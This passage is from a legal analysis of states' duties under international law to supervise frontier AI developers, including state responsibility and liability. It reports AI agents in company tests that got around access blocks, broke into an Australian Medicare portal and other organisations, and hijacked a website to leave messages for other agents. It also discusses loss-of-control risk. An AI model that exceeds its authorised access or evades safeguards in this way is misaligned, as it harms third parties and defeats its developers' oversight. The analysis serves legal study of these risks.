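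A government can shut down a smelter at any time, but once a company publishes an AI model's weights, no government can recall the copies, so nearly all the care has to come before publication. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, the government can still order it to repair or withdraw the model later. A careful state would therefore check a model more strictly before a developer publishes its weights than before the developer offers it as an online service.

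A state can also exercise control through the computers that AI needs. Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out whatever due diligence duties they have by regulating cloud companies and other suppliers of computing power. These suppliers can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access in defined cases. This approach would matter most for countries that host large data centres but have no leading developers.

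Besson also holds that due diligence may not place a disproportionate burden on a state. A government that has tried and run out of means can invoke this limit, but it is a weak defense for one that has not asked its developers for their test results.

### A small chance of disaster

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, risk depends on the combined effect of the probability and size of the harm. A low probability of disastrous harm therefore counts as a risk, as does a high probability of significant harm.

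Suppose a chemical plant near a border has a one in two chance of a leak that would kill two people in the neighbouring country, and a new AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that would kill ten million people abroad. Under Article 2, the state must address both risks. If the duty depended only on probability, it would cover the plant but not the model. Yet multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an expected toll of one for the plant and 1,000 for the model.

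Courts do not do this multiplication. The ICJ said that a court should assess "the risk and level of harm combined" (para 275), but it gave no formula, and the Commission set no numerical threshold. A formula would depend on figures like the one in 10,000, which nobody can measure, and it would let a claimant condemn almost any activity by imagining a large enough disaster. To avoid a duty that covered "virtually any activity", the Commission left out very low probabilities of harm that is merely significant. A judge would more likely ask whether the disaster could plausibly happen and how bad it would be.

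A state also owes more care when the possible disaster is larger. The Commission called an activity "ultra-hazardous" if its danger rarely materialises but is grave when it does. For such activities, it expected states to meet a much higher standard of care in making policy and to enforce that policy more vigorously.

The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) adopts nearly the same definition of risk as the Commission and adds long-term impacts. The Institute is a private body of international lawyers, and its resolution covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. An AI-assisted epidemic would fall outside it. But the resolution shows that leading lawyers still accepted the Commission's definition 24 years later, when they could consider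 the climate opinions of ITLOS, the Inter-American Court and the ICJ. Once there are "plausible indications" of harm from an activity, the resolution also requires a state to have the risk assessed before permitting the activity.

### Whether the danger is foreseeable

A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but an activity can become foreseeably risky after it starts. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous because of an earthquake. Similarly, a model that seemed safe at release may become dangerous when users find a way around its safeguards or connect it to new tools.

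Governments' own statements are some of the best evidence that they foresaw the danger. In November 2023 the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is not legally binding, but it makes it hard for either government to claim that it had never considered the possibility.

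In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

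A court should give developers' many public warnings less weight than the tests. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that many people saw the warnings as a way to advertise how powerful the models were. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to obtain rules that would hold back its smaller competitors. A commercial motive would not make a warning false, but it would give a government a reason to check the claim, which due diligence requires anyway.

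Experts disagree much more about whether AI could escape human control and kill nearly everyone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Many respondents put it far lower. The *International AI Safety Report* also found wide disagreement about loss of control.

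The risk can still be foreseeable in law despite this disagreement. The Commission's standard is what a properly informed observer would have recognised, and an observer can recognise a risk without knowing its size. The test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons probably already meet that standard. Models hacked other organisations during tests in 2026, which showed that a mild form of loss of control can happen. Extinction is the hardest case to prove, but a claimant would rarely need to prove it, because the same safety tests and reports would be reasonable precautions against the smaller disasters.

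### Why the UN panel is not yet an IPCC

A claimant would need stronger evidence to persuade a court to impose the "stringent" standard that the ICJ applied to climate change. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that science helped the ICJ establish a risk of significant harm and determine how much diligence states owed. The IPCC's reports served both purposes. According to Carbon Brief's *What the world court’s landmark opinion means for climate change*, the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair and eight other climate scientists in November 2024.

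For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel as the first global scientific body on AI, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel's members include scientists from the United States and China. In July 2026 the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

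The panel has much less authority than the IPCC. Its first full report is not due until 2027. Its members are independent experts whose findings, unlike the IPCC's summaries, do not need government approval. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, so it would feel free to reject their conclusions.

A court could still use the panel's work to show that informed scientists see a serious risk. But it would have a much harder time calling the risk "indisputably established", as the ICJ did for climate change. The panel warned, however, that clear evidence may arrive too late to be used. The precautionary approach exists for that situation, so a court might require substantial care over AI even if it did not use the word "stringent".

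### What the state would have to do

**Supervision or licensing.** The Commission's articles require a state to authorise a hazardous activity before it begins. Article 6 extends this requirement to any major change in the activity and to any change that would make a harmless activity dangerous. For AI, such changes might include training a much larger model or connecting a chatbot to laboratory equipment. The articles also cover activities that began before the rules applied, so a state would have to review models already in use. If a developer broke the conditions of its authorisation, the state could withdraw it.

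The ICJ has not said that custom always requires a licence. A state without a licensing system could therefore comply if its officials learned about dangerous models in time and had the power to stop them. Officials would not have to run the laboratories, because the Commission's commentary limits the state's role over private operators to setting and applying suitable rules.

**Risk assessment before training and release.** The duty to assess risks beforehand has the firmest basis in the case law, although those cases concerned rivers and the climate. The company can do the assessment, and usually would, but the Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A government that only files the company's report does not meet this standard.

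An assessment before training can establish whether the developer has secured its computers against theft, planned its tests and decided what results would make it stop. Nobody can reliably predict exactly what the model will be able to do, but tests during training and before release can measure its abilities. An assessment made only before release would come too late if a spy had already stolen the model or the model had already broken out of a test.

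**Incident reporting.** No international court has ordered a state to collect reports of AI accidents. But a state that must stay informed about a danger can hardly do so if its companies are allowed to keep accidents secret. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests reporting incidents within about 72 hours. Its list of reportable incidents includes stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control.

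**Notification of other states.** The duty to notify states at risk may mean telling one neighbour in the case of a river, but it could mean telling every country in the case of a frontier model. The Institute of International Law's resolution has a workable rule for areas outside national control, which is to notify all other states, including through international organisations. If the United States learned that a new model could find serious flaws in software that hospitals use worldwide, it might have to warn other governments early enough for them to repair the software, though it could withhold details that would help an attacker. The six-month wait in the Commission's articles would be impractical for companies that release new models every few months.

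**Cooperation.** The ICJ recognised a customary duty to co-operate on the environment, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to AI. If the court did so, states could not treat their contribution as "entirely voluntary" and beyond scrutiny (para 306). ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a modest agreement modelled on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which set common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. The agreement would bind states only on loss of control and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for systems above a threshold of computing power and capability.

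A state could follow all these steps and still be careless. Besson argues that courts increasingly check whether a state has completed the right procedures, because this is easier than judging what was reasonable and draws fewer accusations of judicial activism. But a thorough report that finds a grave danger does little good if officials then let the company proceed without fixing it.

### How the laws in force compare

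A state cannot prove its diligence just by showing that everyone obeyed its laws. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that defence when Britain raised it. But a state's laws are still the best evidence of what its government has done. The table compares the main rules in force in late 2026. California's law counts toward American diligence because international law treats the United States as one state.

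| Measure | US federal | California | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No general requirement | No | Security assessment and filing for many public services | No, but the regulator can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| Risk assessment before training | No | No separate duty | No general duty | Partly, since risks from development count | No |
| Risk assessment before release | Voluntary testing | Yes, by the developer | Yes, with a focus on content | Yes, by the developer | Voluntary testing |
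| Incident reports | No general AI duty | Yes, usually within 15 days | Under general cybersecurity rules | Yes, for serious incidents | No general AI duty |
| Warning foreign governments | No specific duty | No | No specific duty | No specific duty to states outside the EU | No specific duty |
| Cooperation on AI safety | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary outside the EU | Voluntary |

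The United States can argue that it stops dangerous models in practice, whatever its statutes require. Kahn and Forlini report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and invited developers to give the government access 30 days before release. Later that week the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to delay a model's initial release.

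The argument against the United States is stronger. The same executive order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing, so a developer may refuse the tests. Due diligence calls for a system that still works when a company does not want to cooperate. The controls on Fable came after its release, when it might already have caused harm. The Trump administration had also rescinded a 2023 order that required frontier developers to share safety test information with the government, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to seek information actively.

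California fills part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The Act defines catastrophic risk to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, wherever the victims are. But no official has to approve an assessment before release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for these companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American states have passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while stricter bills have failed.

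China's system looks closest to what the Commission's articles require. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The government can block a service that fails. China could therefore make a good case that it has control over its developers, though that is not the only question.

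However, these rules mostly protect China. Much of the assessment concerns political and other unlawful content, and the 2023 measures exempt developers that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore publish a model's weights for foreigners to download without going through this procedure. This exemption is a serious weakness because the prevention duty exists to protect other states. Chinese models also run abroad. For example, Kahn and Forlini describe an American company, Hugging Face, running one on its own servers.

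The EU's AI Act has the most complete set of binding duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The strongest objection to the Act is that it defines "systemic risk" by its impact on the EU's own market and people, while a prevention duty would also require assessing harm elsewhere. The Act also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. Still, the EU is home to few leading developers, so its member states have less dangerous activity to supervise than the United States or China.

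The United Kingdom can cite its AI Security Institute as evidence of due diligence. The Institute has unusual technical expertise and tests many frontier models with their developers' agreement, but it has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single, independent, statutory oversight body, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Good voluntary testing may even weaken the government's defence. If the Institute found that a model developed in London could help make a virus and the government had no power to act, the finding would show that the government knew of the danger.

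### Lost benefits and the race with rivals

Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would delay new medicines and other benefits, and that a careful country would fall behind a careless one. A court applying due diligence would take the first point into account by weighing the benefits when it decided which measures were reasonable. In its articles, the Commission assumes that a hazardous activity is usually important to the economy of the state that hosts it, and gives other states no veto. Those benefits would count heavily against a ban on training large models, but much less against a duty to report accidents.

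Safeguards can also do harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing its requests, which looked too much like preparations for an attack. The ICJ recognised that measures against one danger can create another (para 285). A diligent government would therefore have to ensure that its safety rules left defenders with usable tools.

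The race with China is a harder problem, because if the United States paused and China did not, the world might face the same danger from a different country. A court might therefore accept that one state need not halt development alone. But a rival's carelessness does not generally release a state from its own customary duties, and most of the measures in the table would take little time. Not all of the leading American companies oppose rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the pace of development needed to slow down.

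A government that says it must build powerful AI first, because the technology would be dangerous in a rival's hands, has already accepted that AI can do grave harm across borders. This also weakens any claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

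## When a state is responsible for harm by a company's AI

The law of state responsibility determines when a government has breached an international obligation, including its duty of due diligence over AI developers, and what it then owes. The main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, but the ICJ relies on them, and lawyers generally accept most of them as customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations.

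In June 2026, an American company's AI entered an Australian government system, although no one had told it to. The incident was minor, but it raises nearly all the questions a serious one would.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running an internal test that required an AI agent to find out about Australian spending on medicines. The agent tried a public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but was repeatedly blocked. It got around the blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend" and that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records, according to ABC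 News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and emailed Australia on 10 September. Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it. The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in New York on 23 September.

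That breach was one of several. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem describes a fourth Anthropic incident and reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring and used it to leave messages for other agents.

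Albanese set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He promised "legal consequences", Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. He renewed his call for global standards after news that agents had also targeted American government sites, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September.

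Albanese directed his public complaints at OpenAI. Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law, and the American government does not appear to have officially responded to the incident. ABC News reported that around the same time, President Trump said he would form an "AI Force" but continued to call fears about AI a "hoax". A formal Australian protest to Washington would have been valuable evidence for those who think that customary law already covers AI.

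### Whether OpenAI's act was an American act

Article 4 of the responsibility articles makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, courts, armed forces and regional governments. OpenAI is none of these. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. The Commission's commentary gives the example of security firms that a state hires to guard prisons. A company testing its own product is not exercising governmental authority.

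Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ interpreted control strictly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Regulating OpenAI or buying its products gives the United States far less than effective control over a particular test the company runs.

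Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own by adopting it. Iran did so in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy and kept the hostages. The United States has not endorsed the Medicare intrusion, so the intrusion was not its act.

The answer would probably be the same for a Chinese company. Even state ownership is not enough by itself, according to the commentary, and approving a model for release is not an instruction to break into foreign computers. But if China supervised the company closely, it would be easier to show that China could have prevented the harm and did not.

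### Whether the United States broke its own duty

A claim against the United States would therefore have to concern the government's own carelessness. The ICJ confirmed in its climate opinion that such a claim does not depend on attributing the company's conduct to the state. But it would succeed only if the prevention duty, or the principle in *Corfu Channel*, covers data intrusions, which many lawyers dispute.

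Responsibility would then depend on what the American government knew, and when. By 18 June it knew that frontier models were becoming good at hacking. British testers had published striking results in April, and the White House was arranging its own tests of models' cyber capabilities that month. No public evidence shows that the government knew agents were leaving their tests and entering other people's systems. The German hijacking had already happened but became public only in September. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The government would not automatically be treated as knowing what the company knew, but it might have learned of those warnings if it had required safety reports.

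After the July disclosures, the United States could no longer say it had no notice. A careful government would then have made developers search their records for other victims and tell those victims quickly. OpenAI searched its records but waited 30 days to tell Australia. No general federal rule required it to report, and California's reporting law probably did not apply either, because it covers loss of control of a model only when someone is killed or injured.

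This delay is the best basis for an Australian claim. During those 30 days, OpenAI knew that an Australian government server had a flaw an outsider could exploit, and Australia did not. Meeting a duty to warn would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI has said it waited because it wanted to give a full account, and Smalley and Greig quote its admission that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

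A claim about the intrusion itself is weaker but could still succeed. OpenAI has since cut its research environments off from the live internet and given agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its present monitoring would have detected the Australian activity. So there were practical measures that would probably have prevented the intrusion. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs. The ICJ has no such rule, but it would have to ask whether a reasonable government would have insisted on these measures in June, before any of the incidents became public.

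### Whether the harm was significant

The prevention duty applies only to significant harm, which the Commission's prevention articles define as harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious. The agent read statistics and file names and left a small test file on the server. As of September, investigators believed it had not accessed any personal information. The clearest loss was the time officials spent finding out what had happened. None of the people in government whom Stone asked knew what the response had cost.

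On those facts, the harm was probably not significant. Australia could argue that the risk was greater than the actual harm, since an agent that can write to a government server might damage it. But the portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records, so the risk may also have been modest.

Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, which has no such threshold, Australia would have to show that the intrusion infringed its sovereignty. Under the Tallinn Manual, as van Benthem explains, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a government computer is enough. France takes a broad view of which intrusions violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom denies that a separate rule on sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Australia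 would have a stronger case if the agent had altered the statistics or stopped Medicare from paying doctors.

### Lack of intent, and other defences

Nobody at OpenAI meant to break into the portal, but that would not excuse the United States from a due diligence claim, because the claim is about how carefully the state supervised the company. According to the Commission's commentary on the responsibility articles, the state's own intent is also irrelevant unless the rule it broke makes intent relevant.

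Responsibility therefore depends on what each rule requires. Van Benthem asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires any intent, given that AI may harm another state without its user wanting, knowing or being able to predict it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, argues that the UN Charter's ban on force does not. Under Buchan's test, a state breaks the ban if its operation caused the forcible effects, meaning that they would not have occurred without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state would have foreseen them in the ordinary course of events. The Medicare intrusion fell far short of a use of force. But if a state's military AI system blew up a foreign refinery by mistake, the state would still be responsible under this test if the mistake was foreseeable.

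The responsibility articles also list circumstances that excuse a breach, including consent, self-defence, force majeure and necessity. Australia had not consented, and the United States had nothing to defend itself against. Under Article 23, force majeure covers an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The agent's behaviour did not make it impossible for the United States to require secure tests or prompt warnings. A state also loses the defence if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

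The United States might plead necessity, arguing that strict rules would give China a lead that endangered American security. Under Article 25, it would have to show that breaching its duty was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. Hungary failed this test in 1997, when the ICJ rejected its claim that fears for its environment justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. The Court thought the perils too uncertain and saw other ways to deal with them. The United States would have at least as much difficulty, since requiring a company to report a break-in would not give China the lead in AI.

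### What the United States would owe

The duties to end a breach and to guarantee that it will not happen again apply even if no harm has occurred, as the ICJ said in its climate opinion (para 445). The intrusion ended in June, but a failure to regulate can continue after an incident ends. If a court found such a failure, the United States would have to correct it, which would be worth more to Australia than compensation. The correction might be a law that required secure testing and quick reports to foreign victims.

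The state must also repair the damage. Restitution would mean deleting anything the agent had copied. Compensation would cover losses with a financial value, such as the cost of the investigation, but only if there was "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the loss (para 436).

This causal test is hard to meet when the breach is a failure to prevent something. In the 2007 genocide case, the ICJ found that Serbia had not done what it could to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the massacre. Australia would likewise have to show that proper American rules would have kept the agent out, and OpenAI's statement about its new monitoring would help it show this. If the breach was the late warning, Australia could recover only the extra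 costs caused by the delay, which may be very little.

Under Article 39, a court might also reduce any award because of Australia's own negligence, since its portal had a security flaw. The sums would be small anyway. In 2018, the ICJ awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 for the environmental damage Nicaragua caused to Costa Rican wetlands and the costs of dealing with it.

Reparation can also take the form of satisfaction, such as an apology or a court's declaration that a state broke the law. OpenAI's apology does not count as an apology from the United States. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain swept the strait for mines without Albania's permission. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty and that its declaration of the violation was sufficient satisfaction. A similar declaration would suit an intrusion that offended a government but did little damage.

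### If a government had run the test

Suppose the agent had escaped during a test conducted by the American government itself, such as the classified tests of cyber capabilities that the White House provided for in June 2026. The testing agency is an organ of the state, so the intrusion would be an act of the United States. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their instructions. A court would almost certainly treat the AI agent, which is not itself an official, as a tool of the officials running it.

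Attribution is less straightforward for military contractors and national laboratories. A private contractor runs Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The contractor's work might be attributable to the United States under Article 5 if the law had given it governmental authority, or under Article 8 if officials had directed the test. A contract to develop a model would not be enough. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that those people will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state effectively controlled the operation, it is responsible even if they ignored a particular instruction. Evidence that an officer supervised the test would therefore matter more than a Pentagon contract. The same rules would apply to a Chinese company working for the People's Liberation Army.

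Once the intrusion is the state's own act, Australia could rely on the obligation to respect its sovereignty and would not need to prove poor supervision. The lack of intent would then matter much more. Van Benthem imagines a state whose defensive AI, without its operators' knowledge, launches an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. If the sovereignty rule requires intent, the state could avoid responsibility under it, and could do so more easily the more independently its AI acted. If the rule requires only interference, the state would be responsible even for accidents that no amount of care could have prevented.

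A foreseeability test like Buchan's would avoid both results, and after the incidents of 2026, a break-in of this kind would easily meet it. Even if a court required intent for a violation of sovereignty, the government would still owe whatever due diligence is required under the duty of prevention, because that duty covers a state's own activities as well as those of private companies.

### A catastrophe with several causes

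The hardest case is a disaster that models from several countries helped cause. Suppose a terrorist group plans an epidemic with an American company's model, gets further help from a downloaded Chinese model, and rents computers in France. Millions of people die in dozens of countries. None of the three governments had imposed serious safeguards.

Each government would be responsible for its own failure to take care. An injured state could bring a claim against just one of them, because the ICJ held that "the responsibility of a single State" may be invoked alone (para 430). The injured state would have to prove causation only if it wanted compensation.

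In the climate proceedings, the Court divided causation into two questions (para 437). A claimant must show, often with scientific evidence, that climate change caused a particular event or trend, and then how far the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state. The Court rejected both the argument that it was impossible to prove which state caused which damage and the argument that causation should be presumed (para 435).

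For AI, the equivalent would be to show that the models made the epidemic possible, and then to show how much each government's carelessness contributed. In one respect this is easier than for climate change, which results from countless emissions over more than a century. An epidemic might have a few identifiable culprits, and a company's records could show the answers they got from its model. But if the culprits ran the model on their own computers, its developer would have no such records. Stone also points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents have done, so a foreign government might not get the records even if they existed.

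Each state would also say that its own carelessness made no difference. The United States could argue that the terrorists would have caused the epidemic with the Chinese model alone, and China could argue the reverse. If the court accepted both arguments, neither state would pay compensation for the epidemic, although both had been careless.

The ICJ has partly rejected this argument. It held in 2022, in a case about Uganda's war in the Congo, that concurrent causes are not enough to exempt a state from paying reparation, and it repeated this in the climate opinion (para 435). Similarly, in *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay Britain's claim in full because it had failed to warn the ships, even though the Court never found that Albania had laid the mines. But under the genocide judgment, a claimant would still have to show that proper care would have averted the harm, which is especially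 hard when either of two models could have enabled it.

It is also unclear how much each careless state would owe. *Corfu Channel* suggests that any one of them might have to pay for all the harm. The 2022 judgment suggests that a court should sometimes divide responsibility among the states involved, and the ICJ quoted that part of the judgment when it discussed climate change (para 430). Article 47 does not settle this, because it covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as a dangerous experiment that two governments ran together. If three governments each failed to supervise a different company, they would have committed three separate wrongs.

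A court would probably divide the compensation among the responsible states, but it would have no obvious way to calculate their shares, whereas for climate change it could start from each country's emissions. If the amount of damage was uncertain, the court could, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum based on the evidence and on fairness (para 454). The International Court of Justice did this in the Congo case, where the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for more than $11 billion and received $325 million. A state that suffered an AI catastrophe would therefore be much more likely to win a ruling that other states broke the law than to recover most of its losses.

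### Why compensation may be worthless

In principle, reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" (para 450). Money cannot do that for the dead, and after a large enough disaster nobody could cover the survivors' losses. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world economy nearly $14 trillion by the end of 2024, about twice what the American federal government spends in a year. Iraq took three decades to pay $52 billion in compensation for its invasion of Kuwait. If AI killed nearly everyone, as some researchers fear, no claimant, defendant or court would remain.

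Having to pay compensation is also a poor deterrent against the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the risk of causing $10 trillion in harm gives it no more reason to be careful than the risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. Duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing and reporting, do not have this weakness.

For smaller disasters, states have sometimes agreed on treaties that let victims recover compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The two main examples concern nuclear reactors and space objects, and the table compares them with the ordinary law of state responsibility. Its nuclear column describes the 1960 Paris Convention, which covers mostly western European states, along with its later amendments and the supplementary Brussels Convention.

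| | State responsibility | Nuclear accidents | Space objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state that broke its duty | The reactor's operator, then public funds | The launching state |
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Yes, for a breach of due diligence | No | No, for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight |
| Limit on the amount | None | Three layers of cover, at least €1.5 billion in all | None |
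| Time limit | No fixed limit | 10 years for property, 30 for personal injury | Usually one year |
| Who brings the claim | The injured state | The victims, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened | Normally the injured state, through diplomatic channels |

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) traces the nuclear liability system to the United States, where private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and had the federal government cover larger losses. The European system also sends every claim to the operator, even if a supplier was at fault or terrorists attacked the plant. Victims do not have to work out who was at fault, and the operator must have insurance or other funds in place before an accident.

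The rule about terrorists would be especially important for AI, since many of the feared disasters involve deliberate misuse. Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid paying by blaming the criminal who used its model. But Tran doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily. A reactor has one operator, while one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third build it into a medical service. The third may be a small firm in a poor country that could never pay for a major accident. States would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and public guarantees could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the profits.

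The problem of many companies is less serious for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a treaty could make them pay for defined disasters even if someone else later adapted the model. In the Medicare case, the same company built the model, ran the agent and failed to contain it. The cap on payments is a bigger weakness, because an engineered epidemic could cost far more than the Fukushima accident of 2011. The plant's owner had to pay more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for that accident, many times the European minimum, and needed the Japanese government's help to do it.

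The 1972 Space Liability Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, makes a launching state liable for damage even if a private company built and launched the object. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory for it. If two states launch together, the victim can claim the full amount from either. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

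Under a similar treaty for AI, the United States would have owed Australia the cost of any damage the agent did, however carefully it had supervised OpenAI. If the treaty extended the rule on joint launches to separate models, the victims in the epidemic example could claim compensation from any country whose model contributed, which would remove most of the argument about each country's share. Such a treaty is unlikely soon because the United States and China would bear most of the liability. Tran expects their rivalry to make any agreement on liability hard to negotiate.

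A treaty that only made frontier developers carry insurance would require less of the two governments. Tran finds that private insurers work best when they can foresee a risk and cap the loss, so the insurance would not cover the worst disasters. But an insurer has to set its price before anything goes wrong, so it could charge more or refuse cover if a company tested its agents on the open internet.

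## Who could sue, whom, and in which court

A government that wants to sue over another country's AI needs standing, meaning that it is entitled to bring the claim. The court also needs jurisdiction, meaning that the other state has consented to a ruling. Since the 1960s the ICJ has made standing much easier to establish. Jurisdiction still requires consent, which several of the governments that matter most for AI have withdrawn or narrowed.

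### Injured states and everyone else

Under Article 42 of the ILC's articles on state responsibility, an injured state can hold another state responsible for a breach. A state is injured if the other state owed the duty to it individually, as Australia would argue about the Medicare intrusion. It is also injured if the other state owed the duty to a group of states, or to all of them, and the breach specially affects it or undermines the whole arrangement. For example, if the United States and China agreed with others to stop training larger models, secret training by either country would injure every other party.

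Article 48 also lets uninjured states complain if the duty protects a collective interest or is owed to all other states (an obligation *erga omnes*). An uninjured state can demand that the breach end and not happen again, and it can claim reparation on the victims' behalf, but it cannot claim money for itself. These remedies would be enough for a government that mainly wanted another state to start testing its companies' models.

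The International Court of Justice once held that international law did not let a state sue merely to defend a public interest. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa for imposing apartheid on South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a League of Nations mandate. The judges split seven to seven in 1966, and the President's casting vote decided the case against Ethiopia and Liberia. The Court held that the two countries had no legal right of their own in how South Africa treated the territory's people.

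Four years later the Court took a different view in Barcelona Traction. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a power company registered in Canada, and lost because the right to complain about harm to the company belonged to Canada. Although the case did not require it to address the point, the Court added that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that all states have a legal interest in them because the rights involved are so important. Its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

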